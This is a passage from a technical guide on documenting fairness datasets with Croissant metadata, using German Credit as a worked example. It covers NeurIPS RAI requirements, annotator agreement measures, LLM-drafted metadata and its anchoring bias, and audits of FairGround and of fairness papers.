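| Basis for the purpose* | – | – | – |
| Labelling | `description_public` | Description | `rai:dataAnnotationProtocol` |
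| Domain | `domain_class_main` | Domain | `keywords` |
| Fairness tasks studied* | – | Tasks | – |
| Target column | `typical_col_target` | – | `cr:Label` on the column |
| Favourable value | `target_lvl_good` | – | – |
| Years covered | `years_data` | – | `temporalCoverage` |
| Collection period* | – | – | `rai:dataCollectionTimeframe` |
| Last update | `year_last_updated` | Year | `dateModified` |
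| Country | `country` | – | `spatialCoverage` |
| Licence | `license` | – | `license` |
| Consent* | – | – | – |
| Sensitive attributes | `sensitive_attributes` | Sensitive features | `rai:personalSensitiveInformation`, in part |
| Usable sensitive columns | `typical_col_sensitive` | – | – |

The years a dataset describes belong in schema.org's `temporalCoverage`. MLCommons allows any schema.org dataset property in a Croissant file, but this one is neither required nor recommended, so authors can easily miss it. The RAI field `rai:dataCollectionTimeframe` holds the start and end of collection instead. A team that collected 1950s newspapers in 2025 could therefore produce a complete-looking file whose only period is 2025. The collection field also expects a date, so German Credit's estimate of "about 1977–1984, inferred" has to go into a text field.

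Croissant's **sensitive information** field records, for privacy purposes, which kinds of sensitive data a dataset contains. The RAI specification suggests categories such as gender, age, language and socio-economic status, but not race, which an author can add under "Others". FairGround's `typical_col_sensitive`, by contrast, lists only columns that a program can use to form groups.

For German Credit, the inventory of personal information and the list of usable columns should differ. The combined column for sex and marital status belongs in the inventory because it contains personal information, but it must stay off the list of usable columns. Software that built its groups from the inventory would repeat the mistake that Grömping corrected.

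Croissant has no field for **the favourable value** either. It can mark `kredit` as the label but can't record that 1 is the good outcome. Hirzel and Feffer treat favourable labels and protected attributes as the core of fairness metadata, and their functions supply both. A fairness toolkit can't yet get all the metadata it needs from Croissant alone.

An author can fill such gaps with terms from another vocabulary or invented ones, but other software will probably ignore the added terms. MIT-LCP, which makes a tool for generating Croissant files, says the standard Python library for Croissant accepts the tool's extra properties but doesn't read them.

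### The German Credit record

This record describes the corrected file. It is valid JSON-LD, shortened to four of the 21 columns.

```json
{
  "@context": {
    "@vocab": "http://schema.org/",
    "ex": "http://example.com/fairness#",
    "prov": "http://www.w3.org/ns/prov#",
    "rai": "http://mlcommons.org/croissant/RAI/",
    "sc": "http://schema.org/",
    "dct": "http://purl.org/dc/terms/",
    "cr": "http://mlcommons.org/croissant/",
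    "dataType": { "@id": "cr:dataType", "@type": "@vocab" }
  },
  "@type": "sc:Dataset",
  "dct:conformsTo": [
    "http://mlcommons.org/croissant/1.1",
    "http://mlcommons.org/croissant/RAI/1.0"
  ],
  "name": "South German Credit",
  "description": "1,000 loans from a bank in southern Germany, with corrected codes.",
  "url": "https://doi.org/10.24432/C5X89F",
  "license": "https://creativecommons.org/licenses/by/4.0/",
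  "creator": { "@type": "Person", "name": "Ulrike Grömping" },
  "datePublished": "2019",
  "temporalCoverage": "1973/1975",
  "spatialCoverage": { "@type": "Country", "name": "Germany", "identifier": "DEU" },
  "ex:sensitiveColumns": [ { "@id": "loans/alter" }, { "@id": "loans/gastarb" } ],
  "distribution": {
    "@type": "cr:FileObject",
    "@id": "credit.csv",
    "contentUrl": "credit.csv",
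    "encodingFormat": "text/csv"
  },
  "cr:recordSet": {
    "@type": "cr:RecordSet",
    "@id": "loans",
    "cr:field": [
      {
        "@type": "cr:Field",
        "@id": "loans/kredit",
        "description": "1 = paid every instalment on time, 0 = did not",
        "dataType": ["sc:Integer", "cr:Label"],
        "ex:favourableValue": 1,
        "cr:source": { "cr:fileObject": { "@id": "credit.csv" }, "cr:extract": { "cr:column": "kredit" } }
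      },
      {
        "@type": "cr:Field",
        "@id": "loans/alter",
        "description": "Age in years",
        "dataType": "sc:Integer",
        "cr:source": { "cr:fileObject": { "@id": "credit.csv" }, "cr:extract": { "cr:column": "alter" } }
      },
      {
        "@type": "cr:Field",
        "@id": "loans/gastarb",
        "description": "Whether the borrower was a foreign worker",
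        "dataType": "sc:Integer",
        "cr:source": { "cr:fileObject": { "@id": "credit.csv" }, "cr:extract": { "cr:column": "gastarb" } }
      },
      {
        "@type": "cr:Field",
        "@id": "loans/famges",
        "description": "Does NOT give sex or marital status: code 2 mixes men and women",
        "dataType": "sc:Integer",
        "cr:source": { "cr:fileObject": { "@id": "credit.csv" }, "cr:extract": { "cr:column": "famges" } }
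      }
    ]
  },
  "rai:dataLimitations": "Approved borrowers of one bank; bad loans oversampled.",
  "rai:dataBiases": "Applicants whom the bank refused are missing.",
  "rai:personalSensitiveInformation": ["Age", "Foreign worker status", "Sex and marital status, in one combined column"],
  "rai:dataUseCases": "Testing methods that predict repayment. Not validated as evidence about lending today.",
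  "rai:dataSocialImpact": "Readers may mistake results on old loans for findings about present-day banks.",
  "rai:hasSyntheticData": false,
  "prov:wasDerivedFrom": { "@type": "prov:Entity", "name": "German credit data, Open Data LMU" },
  "prov:wasGeneratedBy": [
    { "@type": "prov:Activity", "name": "Grömping repaired the codes, 2019" },
    { "@type": "prov:Activity", "name": "UCI file saved as CSV, values unchanged" }
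  ]
}
```

The context maps each prefix to a vocabulary, and `@vocab` maps every name without a prefix to schema.org. The `ex` prefix is a placeholder for invented terms. The `dataType` line makes a program read `sc:Integer` as a defined term rather than as text.

**The dataset lines** from `@type` to `datePublished` are the ones MLCommons requires, and `dct:conformsTo` names the versions of Croissant and the RAI extension that the file follows. `temporalCoverage` takes a start and end year separated by a slash, and `spatialCoverage` keeps the ISO code for Germany. `ex:sensitiveColumns` points to the two usable columns by their identifiers.

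**The file lines** describe a copy saved as comma-separated text, because UCI's file separates its columns with spaces and Croissant's column lookup is meant for CSV. The short `contentUrl` works if the record and the data are in the same folder, but a published record needs the full download address. The record has no `sha256` line because the checksum has to be computed from the saved copy.

Each field line has an identifier, a description, a type, and the file and column its values come from. Croissant finds a column by its name. The original `german.data` has no column names, so somebody would have to add a header row first, which would create a new file with a new checksum.

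The RAI and provenance lines contain short versions of the cautions from earlier sections and end with the source and the two processing steps in PROV-O terms.

MLCommons also publishes a longer context that defines every Croissant term. It has a comma after its last entry, which JSON doesn't allow, and no line for `prov`, so anyone who copies it should delete the comma and add that line.

### What NeurIPS requires

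Until recently, authors had little reason to fill in the RAI fields. In May 2026, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that every dataset submission to the track must include these fields. The track already required a Croissant file with the core fields.

The hosting guidelines from NeurIPS list the core fields by the part of the file they belong to:

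- **Dataset:** `@context`, `@type`, `name`, `url`, `license`, `conformsTo`, `distribution`, `recordSet`
- **FileObject:** `@id`, `contentUrl`, `encodingFormat`
- **FileSet:** `@id`, `containedIn`, `includes`, `encodingFormat`
- **RecordSet:** `@id`, `field`
- **Field:** `@id`, `dataType`, and either `source` or `value`

The list leaves out `description`, `creator` and `datePublished`, which MLCommons requires, so including them is safest. The table below lists the eight responsible-AI fields. Its second column draws on the guidelines and on NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for filling in these fields.

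| Required field | What the authors have to write |
|---|---|
| `rai:dataLimitations` | Where the data shouldn't be applied, and uses to avoid |
| `rai:dataBiases` | Who is over- or under-represented, with the actual distribution if possible |
| `rai:personalSensitiveInformation` | Each sensitive category present, or that there are none, and the legal and ethical basis for including them |
| `rai:dataUseCases` | What the data are meant to measure, the evidence that they do, and uses nobody has validated |
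| `rai:dataSocialImpact` | Likely benefits, risks of misuse, and steps taken against them |
| `rai:hasSyntheticData` | True or false |
| `prov:wasDerivedFrom` | The address of each source dataset |
| `prov:wasGeneratedBy` | How people or programs collected, cleaned and annotated the data, including the collection period and geographic scope |

`rai:hasSyntheticData` is not among the 20 properties of the 2024 RAI specification, so software written for that version may not recognise it. The German Credit record above has all eight fields, but a submission would need fuller answers and the web address of the Munich source instead of its name.

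NeurIPS provides a validator that checks whether the file is valid JSON, fits the Croissant schema, and has all the required RAI fields, and whether the validator can generate rows from the data in a reasonable time. Reviewers will see a flag on a file without RAI metadata, and the omission may be grounds for rejection. An invalid file, or data that reviewers can't access, may lead to rejection without review. The conference may also remove an accepted paper whose dataset isn't public by the deadline for the final version.

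The rule applies to papers that contribute a dataset, including a processed version of an existing one. A paper that only tests a new method on Adult or German Credit needs no file, so the old benchmarks that most need documentation will get it only if someone volunteers to write it.

### Cards for language-model benchmarks

Croissant describes only a benchmark's data, not its methodology. BenchmarkCards, a template that Sokol and colleagues proposed in 2024 for language-model benchmarks, covers the methodology as well as the objectives, data sources and limitations. The methodology matters because it includes scoring. The official scorer for the reading test DROP, for example, rejects many valid answers, and even a perfect description of the questions would not reveal this.

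A card for a tabular benchmark such as German Credit would explain that the age groups split at 25, which fairness measure the researchers compute, and how to interpret it. The card is written for people choosing a benchmark, but a program can't load data from it. A fairness benchmark therefore needs both a card and a machine-readable dataset record, with the card linking to the exact record.

### Why a valid file can still be false

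A validator checks whether a file follows a set of rules about form. It can't check the German Credit record against the bank in southern Germany that the data came from. Suppose the record contained each of these errors.

| Error | Would the NeurIPS validator catch it? |
|---|---|
| A comma after the last entry | Yes, the file isn't valid JSON |
| `rai:dataBiases` left out | Yes, a required field is missing |
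| Column name typed as `Alter` instead of `alter` | Probably, because the program can't find the column |
| `rai:dataBiases` reads "None known" | No, the field is present |
| `temporalCoverage` reads "2019" | No |
| `famges` described as "sex of the borrower" | No, the column exists and contains integers |
| `ex:favourableValue` set to 0 | No |

The errors that load without a warning are the ones that change research findings. Among them are the last two, which would produce a false gap between men and women and reverse every result about who is favoured.

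Such mistakes appear even in the specification. One of MLCommons' RAI examples describes satellite images of burn scars. Its `rai:dataCollectionType`, which should hold a value such as "Surveys" or "Web Scraping", contains the number and size of the images. Another example gives the name of DICES-350, a dataset of 350 conversations, as "DICES-30". Both properties accept any text.

Converting a record between formats can introduce errors that were not in the source. Piva's program reads one year from each data brief, the last known update, and writes it as both the publication date and the modification date. If the brief gives the year as "present", as it does for the US mortgage data, the program substitutes the year in which it runs. The output is well-formed, but it gives a decades-old resource a publication date of the year the program was run. Piva notes that a later version could separate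 the two dates. For a year marked "unknown", the program writes nothing, which leaves the kind of ambiguous blank that FairGround avoids by using a question mark.

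## Filling in the fields and checking them

Because a validator checks only form, a record is only as accurate as its annotators' reading and the checks that follow.

### The procedure

1. Agree on what each field means, and try the definitions out on a few datasets.
2. Read the paper that introduced the dataset, then its official page, then the works they cite, then whatever a search engine finds under the dataset's name.
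3. Open the data file and compare it with its documentation.
4. Enter each value with its source, a short quotation and the date.
5. Write to the creators about anything still missing.
6. Have a second person fill in the same fields without seeing the first person's answers.
7. Compare the two sets, settle the differences and note the reasons.

A trial run can save a lot of rework, though people tend to skip it. Before their main check of Croissant metadata, Arda and colleagues asked 18 annotators to mark the same 15 values as true or false. Some values were partly right, so they added a middle category for the main check.

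Questions to creators should be short and specific. "Did the bank agree to the release?" is easier to answer than "Please tell us about consent." The reply needs a date, and a label such as "personal communication" so readers know they can't look it up. If nobody replies, the date of the message is still worth recording.

Here is how two invented annotators might fill in part of the record for the original German Credit file.

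| Field | Annotator A | Annotator B | Settled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `country` | DEU | DEU | DEU |
| `years_data` | 1994 | 1973–1975 | 1973–1975 (loans granted) |
| `affiliation` | University of Hamburg | UCI | University of Hamburg |
| `sensitive_attributes` | sex; age; foreign worker | age; foreign worker | age; foreign worker |
| `subject_consent` | n/a | ? | ? |

Annotator A's "1994" is a slip, because the definition of `years_data` is clear and A entered the donation date instead. Correcting it takes a few seconds. The disagreement about sex comes from a conflict between the 1994 code table and Grömping's report, so the notes should name both and explain why the report is right. Annotator B's "UCI" suggests that the definition of `affiliation` is unclear. The team should rewrite it and recheck every record completed under the old wording, which is a lot of work if they find the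 problem after 40 datasets.

The team should also keep both original sets of answers. With only the settled values, nobody can calculate later how often the annotators agreed.

### Four ways of having no answer

Annotators need separate entries for different kinds of missing information.

| Entry | Meaning | German Credit example |
|---|---|---|
| `not stated` | One named source lacks the information | Licence, in the Munich archive's file record |
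| `?` | The annotator searched every likely source and found nothing | The borrowers' consent |
| `n/a` | The question doesn't arise | Number of human labels per loan |
| `none` | The answer is known, and it is zero or "no" | Missing values |

A blank cell always means that nobody has looked yet. `not stated` means that one document doesn't give the value, and `?` means that a full search didn't find it, so an annotator who has read only the paper shouldn't enter `?`.

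Merging "none found" with "not mentioned" can produce false statistics. Suppose that, for ten datasets, three creators describe a bias, two looked for bias and found none, and five don't mention it. A program that treats the last seven datasets alike would report that 30% of the datasets are biased. Among the five datasets that anyone examined, the figure is 60%.

Simson and colleagues have no entry for "not stated". Arda and colleagues do, and use it even when the missing fact appears elsewhere, such as on the dataset's web page. Their human annotators also had to decide for every paper whether the dataset was still receiving updates, so they filled in that field for 100% of papers. A language model working without human review filled it in only for the 8% of papers that mentioned live updates. The difference comes mostly from the instructions.

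### Asking the creators or checking a sample

The data briefs by Fabris and colleagues and the FairGround records by Simson and colleagues went through different checks.

| | Fabris and colleagues | Simson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 226 | 44 |
| Fields per record | 10 | 35 |
| Outside check | Feedback from 79 creators and practitioners | None described |
| Inside check | Not the main safeguard | Third author reviewed a random subset |
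| Most likely to catch | Facts that nobody published | Slips and misread definitions |

Creators can supply facts that reading would not uncover, such as who labelled the images. They may also prefer a flattering account of their own work, and for old datasets there may be nobody left to ask. A colleague is always available but usually reads the same sources. For example, two annotators who trust the 1994 code table will wrongly agree that German Credit has a sex column.

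Simson and colleagues don't give the size of the reviewed subset in their account of the procedure, and it matters. Their 44 records of 35 fields make 1,540 entries. If a reviewer checked 100 of them at random and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), or about 45 wrong entries. A small random sample is also likely to miss a rare but serious error. If one dataset out of 44 had its favourable value reversed, a reviewer who checked a tenth of the entries at random would have a 90% chance of missing it.

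It is safer to check every entry in the fields that can reverse a result or cause legal trouble, and to sample the rest. For FairGround, the target column, favourable value, sensitive columns and licence add up to 176 entries, which two people could check in a few days.

### What dataset papers leave out

Arda and colleagues' CroissantMiner is a benchmark for software that reads a dataset paper and fills in the Croissant metadata. It covers 602 papers and 30 fields (ten core fields and 20 RAI fields). Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, drafted every field for every paper. For 102 of the papers, 22 volunteers rated the drafts as correct, partially correct or not correct, giving 9,595 ratings of 3,060 values. A majority vote settled 95% of the values, and the authors decided the rest.

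The table shows how many of the 102 papers contain information for some of the fields.

| Field | Papers with the information |
|---|---|
| Intended uses | 100% |
| Limitations | 95% |
| Annotation procedure | 93% |
| Known biases | 74% |
| Labels per item | 57% |
| Plan for maintenance | 51% |
| Annotators' demographics | 43% |
| Sensitive information | 30% |
| Collection period | 26% |
| Licence | 24% |
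| Handling of missing data | 13% |

These figures cover only what the papers report, and the datasets may be better documented. Most creators who name a licence probably do so on the download page, so the 76% without one in the paper are `not stated` rather than `?`. The 30% for sensitive information is hard to interpret, because a collection of maths problems may have none to report. A missing collection period is more worrying, because a download page usually shows only when somebody uploaded the file.

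Download pages are also incomplete. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) applied a checklist to the documentation of 100 popular datasets on Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and UCI. Information on how to use a dataset was the most common, while maintenance and the process that generated the data were very poorly documented. An annotator therefore needs the paper to learn how the data were generated and the download page to find the licence, and will often have to ask the creators when the data were collected.

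### Measuring how far annotators agree

The share of values on which two people agree can be high by luck alone, so most published measures correct for chance:

agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than guessing, and a negative score means worse than guessing. The measures differ in how they estimate chance agreement.

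| | B: correct | B: not correct |
|---|---|---|
| **A: correct** | 90 | 5 |
| **A: not correct** | 5 | 0 |

They agree on 90 values, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each rater answers "correct" 95% of the time.

Scott's pi assumes that guessing raters would answer at random in the observed proportions, here 95% "correct" and 5% "not correct". Two such raters would both choose "correct" 0.95 × 0.95 of the time and both choose "not correct" 0.05 × 0.05 of the time.

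- Chance agreement = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905
- Pi = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05

Gwet's AC1 assumes that raters guess only on hard cases, and treats a lopsided split of labels between categories as a sign that most cases were easy. For two categories, its chance agreement is twice the product of their shares of the labels.

- Chance agreement = 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095
- AC1 = (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) ≈ 0.89

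With more than two categories, the chance agreement in AC1 is the sum of p × (1 − p) over all categories, divided by the number of categories minus one, where p is each category's share of the ratings.

The same 100 pairs of ratings therefore look nearly perfect on one measure and very poor on the other. The earlier toxic-comment example, where Krippendorff's alpha was also about −0.05, has the same counts.

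Both raters approved nearly everything, so 0.89 is a fair summary for someone deciding whether to accept a batch of drafts. But the two raters flagged ten values between them and never flagged the same one, so −0.05 is more informative for someone who wants to know whether raters can find the mistakes. Anyone who publishes an agreement score should publish the table of counts with it.

A field that is nearly always empty can also have a high AC1. Only 4% of the 102 papers describe how the creators filled in missing values, and that field has an AC1 of 0.93. The raters agreed that the information was absent, which doesn't show that they would agree on how to describe it if it were present.

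### Why "publisher" scored below zero

The publisher field's AC1 could fall to −0.09 when raters disagree about what "publisher" means. Suppose a NeurIPS paper by researchers at ETH Zurich describes a dataset hosted on Hugging Face, and the draft value is "NeurIPS". A rater who takes the publisher to be the venue marks it correct, while raters who take it to be the host or the authors' institution mark it not correct. The same disagreement then repeats from paper to paper.

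Raters who consistently apply different definitions may agree less often than raters who guess. If the three ratings were equally common, chance agreement under AC1 would be one third, and a score of −0.09 would mean that pairs of raters agreed on about 27% of papers.

Adding raters doesn't fix an ambiguous field, because the majority value depends on which raters happened to get that paper. Splitting the field into `host`, `venue` and `affiliation` fixes it, as does defining the field in one sentence with an example. For German Credit, a definition such as "the organisation that makes the file available" gives UCI and rules out Hamburg.

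### Letting a model write the first draft

Arda and colleagues tested 24 extraction systems on 88 of the checked papers. Each field gets a score from 0 to 1. Software compares short values such as dates with the reference answer, and a language model grades longer ones, giving half a point for a partly correct answer. A system scores 0 on a field if it invents a value that the paper lacks or misses one that the paper contains. Fields that both the reference and the system leave empty don't count.

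The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper in a single pass, scored 0.709. Arda and colleagues also tried four designs that divided the task into steps for one or more AI agents, but all four did worse with the same model.

| Design | Score | Documented RAI fields left empty |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass over the whole paper | 0.709 | 2.4% |
| One agent that chooses its own tools | 0.652 | 13.4% |
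| Five specialists working in parallel | 0.647 | 10.9% |
| Plan, extract, then criticise | 0.624 | 14.8% |
| Find relevant passages, then extract | 0.566 | 12.9% |

Information tends to get lost between the steps. For example, according to the MMLU paper, graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions for this general-knowledge test. The specialist responsible for annotators left their demographics empty, even though other specialists had recorded the students under data collection and the annotation procedure. A human team that divides the fields among its members could lose facts in the same way, so each annotator should read the whole paper.

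A single-pass draft costs only about 13 cents a paper with Sonnet 4.6, and the labs have released stronger models since this test. Scores vary a lot by field. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.98 on names but 0.42 on licences, where the best score of any system was 0.59. Part of the problem is that models tend to fill in fields that the paper doesn't cover. An invented licence is worse than a blank field because a user may rely on it.

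### The anchoring problem

Annotators produced the reference answers in CroissantMiner by correcting drafts from Sonnet 4.5. People tend to accept a plausible answer when they see one, an effect called anchoring. Arda and colleagues therefore left Sonnet 4.5 out of the ranking. It scored 0.861, far above every other system.

They also measured the effect by having ten of the papers rated again, starting from drafts by another model, GPT-5.4, with the rest of the procedure unchanged.

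| Model | Score with Sonnet 4.5's drafts as the starting point | Score with GPT-5.4's drafts as the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.824 | 0.634 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.673 | 0.930 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.695 | 0.681 |

Whichever model wrote the drafts scored far higher than the others. The order of the other systems hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.90), so the comparison between them seems sound, at least on ten papers. Models related to the one that wrote the drafts had a smaller advantage.

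For people who write dataset records, the reference answers matter more than the ranking. The "human-checked" answers depended heavily on who wrote the first draft, even though the papers and rules were the same both times. Annotators rated 83.4% of Sonnet 4.5's values as fully correct, but some of that approval must reflect a willingness to accept any reasonable wording. The coverage figures may be slightly biased in the same way, since an annotator who sees an empty field may not search the paper for an answer.

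This is why the second annotator in the procedure works without seeing the first one's answers. The same rule should apply to a model's answers, although it gives up some of the time that drafts save. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) reports interviews with users of SCILIRE, a system that extracts data from scientific papers for people to check. One user guessed that a recent review might have gone twice as fast with it, but the users also insisted on inspecting the results before accepting them. A reasonable compromise is for one annotator to correct a model's draft of the whole record while another fills in the most important fields from scratch.

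### Is documentation unpaid box-ticking?

All this takes time, and the people who do it rarely get much credit. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 publications about dataset documentation, 51 of which propose a tool or framework. Thirty of the 51 never mention involving the people who would use the tool or be affected by it, and only two describe building those people's input into the design.

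One review of documentation tools found that they leave most of the work to individuals. A datasheet includes a question about how much crowdworkers earned, for example, which a researcher may be able to answer only from another department's records. Other forms require engineers with no training in ethics to predict social harms. Automation doesn't remove this work, because somebody still has to check the output. The reviewed publications rarely discuss how much work this takes. One reports that creating a template for FactSheets, a documentation format for AI systems, takes between six and 24 hours, but that covers designing the form, not filling it in.

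Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues also point out that most proposals came without evidence that the tool improves transparency or accountability. This is the most damaging part of the objection, because the burden is hard to justify without a proven benefit.

Arda and colleagues cite an analysis which found that creators complete the responsible-AI sections of Hugging Face's dataset pages less than 2% of the time, which suggests that many researchers don't think the work is worthwhile. Making it compulsory can also cause problems. In a survey of authors with accepted papers in the 2025 NeurIPS datasets track, 16% had run into difficulties with their submission, mostly over hosting the data and generating Croissant files. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) warns that standards can make publishing harder for inexperienced or underfunded researchers. Even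 CroissantMiner relied on unpaid annotators, who gave a median of 461 ratings each, although eight of them became co-authors.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a US non-profit, analysed 37 proposed documentation methods and 21 empirical studies. It lists several ways documentation might help, including informing people about a system's limits and risks, helping teams work together, prompting developers to think about ethics, and reinforcing good practice. CDT calls these mechanisms theoretical, so they give reason to expect a benefit but don't prove one.

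One person's work can serve many others. Grömping's correction, for example, could help everyone who uses German Credit, provided that the file comes with a warning.

The objection also applies much more to some fields than to others. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues criticise the data briefs for dropping the datasheet's reflective questions without discussing what is lost. The criticism is fair for a new dataset, because a question such as "Whom might this harm?" can still change what a team collects. It is too late for that with a dataset from 1994, and only its creators could say what they considered. But outsiders can establish which file it is, what the codes mean and which outcome is favourable, as the data briefs and FairGround show.

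Institutions could take over much of the remaining work from individuals, as Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues recommend. An archive can compute row counts, checksums and missing values for every file it hosts, and a conference can provide a drafting tool and someone to answer questions. Funders could pay for annotators' time. Creators would then have to supply only what they alone know, such as when they collected the data and what the participants agreed to.

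## Auditing benchmarks with the records

Auditors can use a collection of checked records to test other people's claims. They can check where a corpus's data come from, whether a paper's datasets support its conclusion, and whether a method that reduces bias on three datasets also does so on others.

### Auditing a collection

Simson and colleagues report that nearly 60% of FairGround's datasets come from the United States. Their country table gives 28 of 47, but the corpus has only 44 datasets. Sorting their list of datasets by country gives a different count.

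| Country | Datasets | Recount | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Folktables (10), COMPAS (3), medical spending surveys (3), Communities (2), Law School (2), Adult, mortgage data, firefighters' exam, New York stops, Chicago police list | 25 | 28 |
| Portugal | Bank Marketing (4), Student (2) | 6 | 6 |
| Germany | German Credit (4) | 4 | 4 |
| None | Synthetic data (3) | 3 | 3 |
| Hungary, Switzerland and United States | Heart Disease | 1 | 1 |
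| Netherlands, Slovenia, Taiwan, Turkey, "World" | One each | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | | **44** | **47** |

The recount gives 25 of 44, or 57%. The published table has three extra American datasets, which are probably about law. Simson and colleagues give economics and law 23.4% each. That is 11 out of 47, and no whole number out of 44 gives the same figure, so these shares also come from a list of 47. Economics does have 11 datasets (Adult and the ten from Folktables), but law has only eight, even counting the firefighters' exam, which led to a US Supreme Court case. Simson and colleagues excluded four COMPAS files from the corpus, and three of them may have stayed in the spreadsheet behind the table.

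The mistake changes the result by only three percentage points. The choice of what to count matters much more.

| Unit | United States | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 25 | 44 | 57% |
| Files, without synthetic data | 25 | 41 | 61% |
| Families (files with the same base name) | 10 | 22 | 45% |
| Rows | 11.9 million | 12.1 million | 98% |

All four shares are correct. They differ mostly because Folktables supplies ten files and over nine million rows but is a single family. Averaging a method's results over every file gives American data 57% of the weight. Counting families is the better way to find how many independent sources the corpus has. Heart Disease counts as non-American here, and classifying it as American would raise the family share to 50%.

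An audit should therefore state its unit of counting and publish the list behind the count. The recount was possible only because Simson and colleagues printed every dataset with its row count. Their list also shows that, apart from the drug survey labelled "World", the only datasets in the corpus from outside Europe and the United States come from Taiwan and Turkey, which a single percentage would not show.

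### Auditing a paper's claim

If a paper tests a method on German Credit and Adult and concludes that it "reduces gender bias in credit decisions", an auditor can compare each part of that claim with the two datasets' metadata records.

| | Claim | German Credit | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Loan applicants | Approved borrowers of one bank | People in a US household survey |
| Years | Today | 1973–1975 | 1993–1994 |
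| Place | Anywhere | Southern Germany | United States |
| Task | Decide who gets credit | Predict who pays every instalment on time | Predict who earns over $50,000 |
| Groups | Women and men | Sex can't be recovered | Sex, sometimes reported by a relative |

The most serious mismatch is the missing sex column, which rules out German Credit. The years and places the data cover limit how far a result generalizes, and the Folktables experiments suggest that place can matter a great deal. The task mismatch can be fixed by rewording the claim to be about income instead of credit. The narrower claim is that, on US survey data from 1994, the method reduced the gap between men and women in predicted high income. That may still be worth publishing.

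This audit works only if the paper identifies its file, target, features and groups. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, checked how often papers do. They read 142 publications and their supplements and searched for code. The publications used 36 tabular datasets, giving 280 paper-dataset pairs, of which 262 involved a prediction task.

| Detail | Pairs without enough information |
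|---|---|
| Target variable | 41 of 262 (16%) |
| Sensitive attributes | 23 of 262 (9%) |
| Features | 98 of 262 (37%), plus 34 (13%) where a reader has to guess |
| Source code for the analysis | 172 of 280 (61%) |

Good documentation lets readers find a mistaken choice, but it doesn't make the choice correct. Ten of the 22 papers on German Credit report extracting sex or gender from the dataset, which is a mistake.

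The people in a paper's analysis may also differ from the people in the dataset. Simson, Fabris and Kern found 69 papers that used COMPAS, and 59 of them explained how they handled race. Only one kept all six categories, while 38 deleted some groups and 20 merged them. Of the 59, 53 ended up with two groups. In the two-year file, keeping only Black and white defendants removes 894 of 6,172 people, including all the Hispanic, Asian and Native American defendants. An auditor should apply the paper's filters to the record's group counts before comparing populations.

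The Bank Marketing dataset shows how much such choices can change results. Nine papers used seven versions of it. Between them, they used two of its four files, treated age, job or marital status as the sensitive attribute, and split age into two groups by three rules. Simson, Fabris and Kern trained 13 models on each version and ranked them, averaging over ten random splits of the data. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other and about 0 when they are unrelated.

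Model rankings by predictive performance (F1 score) had an average correlation of 0.75 between versions, while rankings by fairness (equalized odds difference) had an average correlation of 0.04. In one comparison, the second-fairest model on one version was the second-least fair on another. Noise probably explains some of this, because a small change can reorder models with similar scores. But the fairest and least fair models differed by 0.10 on average, so they were not all tied. Bank Marketing has at least seven versions, so a paper that reports which model is fairest on it has a result for only one of them.

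The audit can also reveal groups that no dataset covers. Simson, Fabris and Kern compared their 36 datasets with the grounds of discrimination in international human rights documents and in US and EU law. No dataset recorded religion or belief. Three recorded disability or health, but no paper used those columns as sensitive attributes. Data on wealth and social position were more common, though researchers usually treated them as ordinary features or as the target. These benchmarks therefore cannot fully test a claim that a method protects "legally protected groups".

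The papers date from 2021 or earlier. Simson, Fabris and Kern also checked papers from 2023 and found largely the same habits, except that many researchers had adopted Folktables.

Authors could prevent most of these problems with one sentence, such as this one for German Credit: "We used `south_german_credit` (SHA-256 checksum in the appendix), predicted `kredit` with 1 as the good outcome, used every other column except `famges`, split age at 25, and dropped no rows."

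### Auditing a method

To audit a method, an auditor needs its results on many datasets. FairGround's authors tested seven methods for reducing bias.

| Method | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Fair Representations | Before training | Recodes people's data to hide their group |
| Disparate Impact Remover | Before training | Shifts feature values so that groups look alike |
| Adversarial Debiasing | During training | Penalises a model if a second model can guess the group from its predictions |
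| Meta-Algorithm | During training | Adds a chosen fairness measure as a constraint |
| GerryFair | During training | Seeks fairness for many overlapping subgroups |
| Grid Search Reduction | During training | Trains many reweighted models and picks a compromise |
| Group-Specific Thresholds | After training | Uses a different cut-off for each group |

They ran each method and a baseline (plain logistic regression) on all 136 scenarios, with five random splits of the data:

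136 scenarios × 8 models × 5 splits = 5,440 models

Each result is a delta score, the method's score minus the baseline's. If the baseline has a demographic parity difference of 0.20 and a method lowers it to 0.12, the delta is −0.08. A large share of the deltas were within 0.01 of zero, so popular methods often had almost no effect. Where a method did reduce unfairness, accuracy often fell too.

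No method was consistently best. Learning Fair Representations, Grid Search Reduction and Adversarial Debiasing tended to rank well, but their ranks varied widely between scenarios. Learning Fair Representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model, and Adversarial Debiasing could improve fairness but greatly reduce accuracy. Some runs hit a time limit. An auditor should check how a ranking treats failures, because a method that crashes on hard datasets will look better if the average excludes its failed runs.

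The choice of datasets can determine which methods look useful. Disparate Impact Remover, GerryFair and the after-training method each came first on a fairness measure for at least one dataset in the full corpus, but never for Adult, COMPAS or German Credit, the three most popular datasets in the field. Some of these results may be due to chance, since three datasets give a method few opportunities to come first. Even so, a researcher who tested only on these three would have had no evidence that these methods are ever the best choice.

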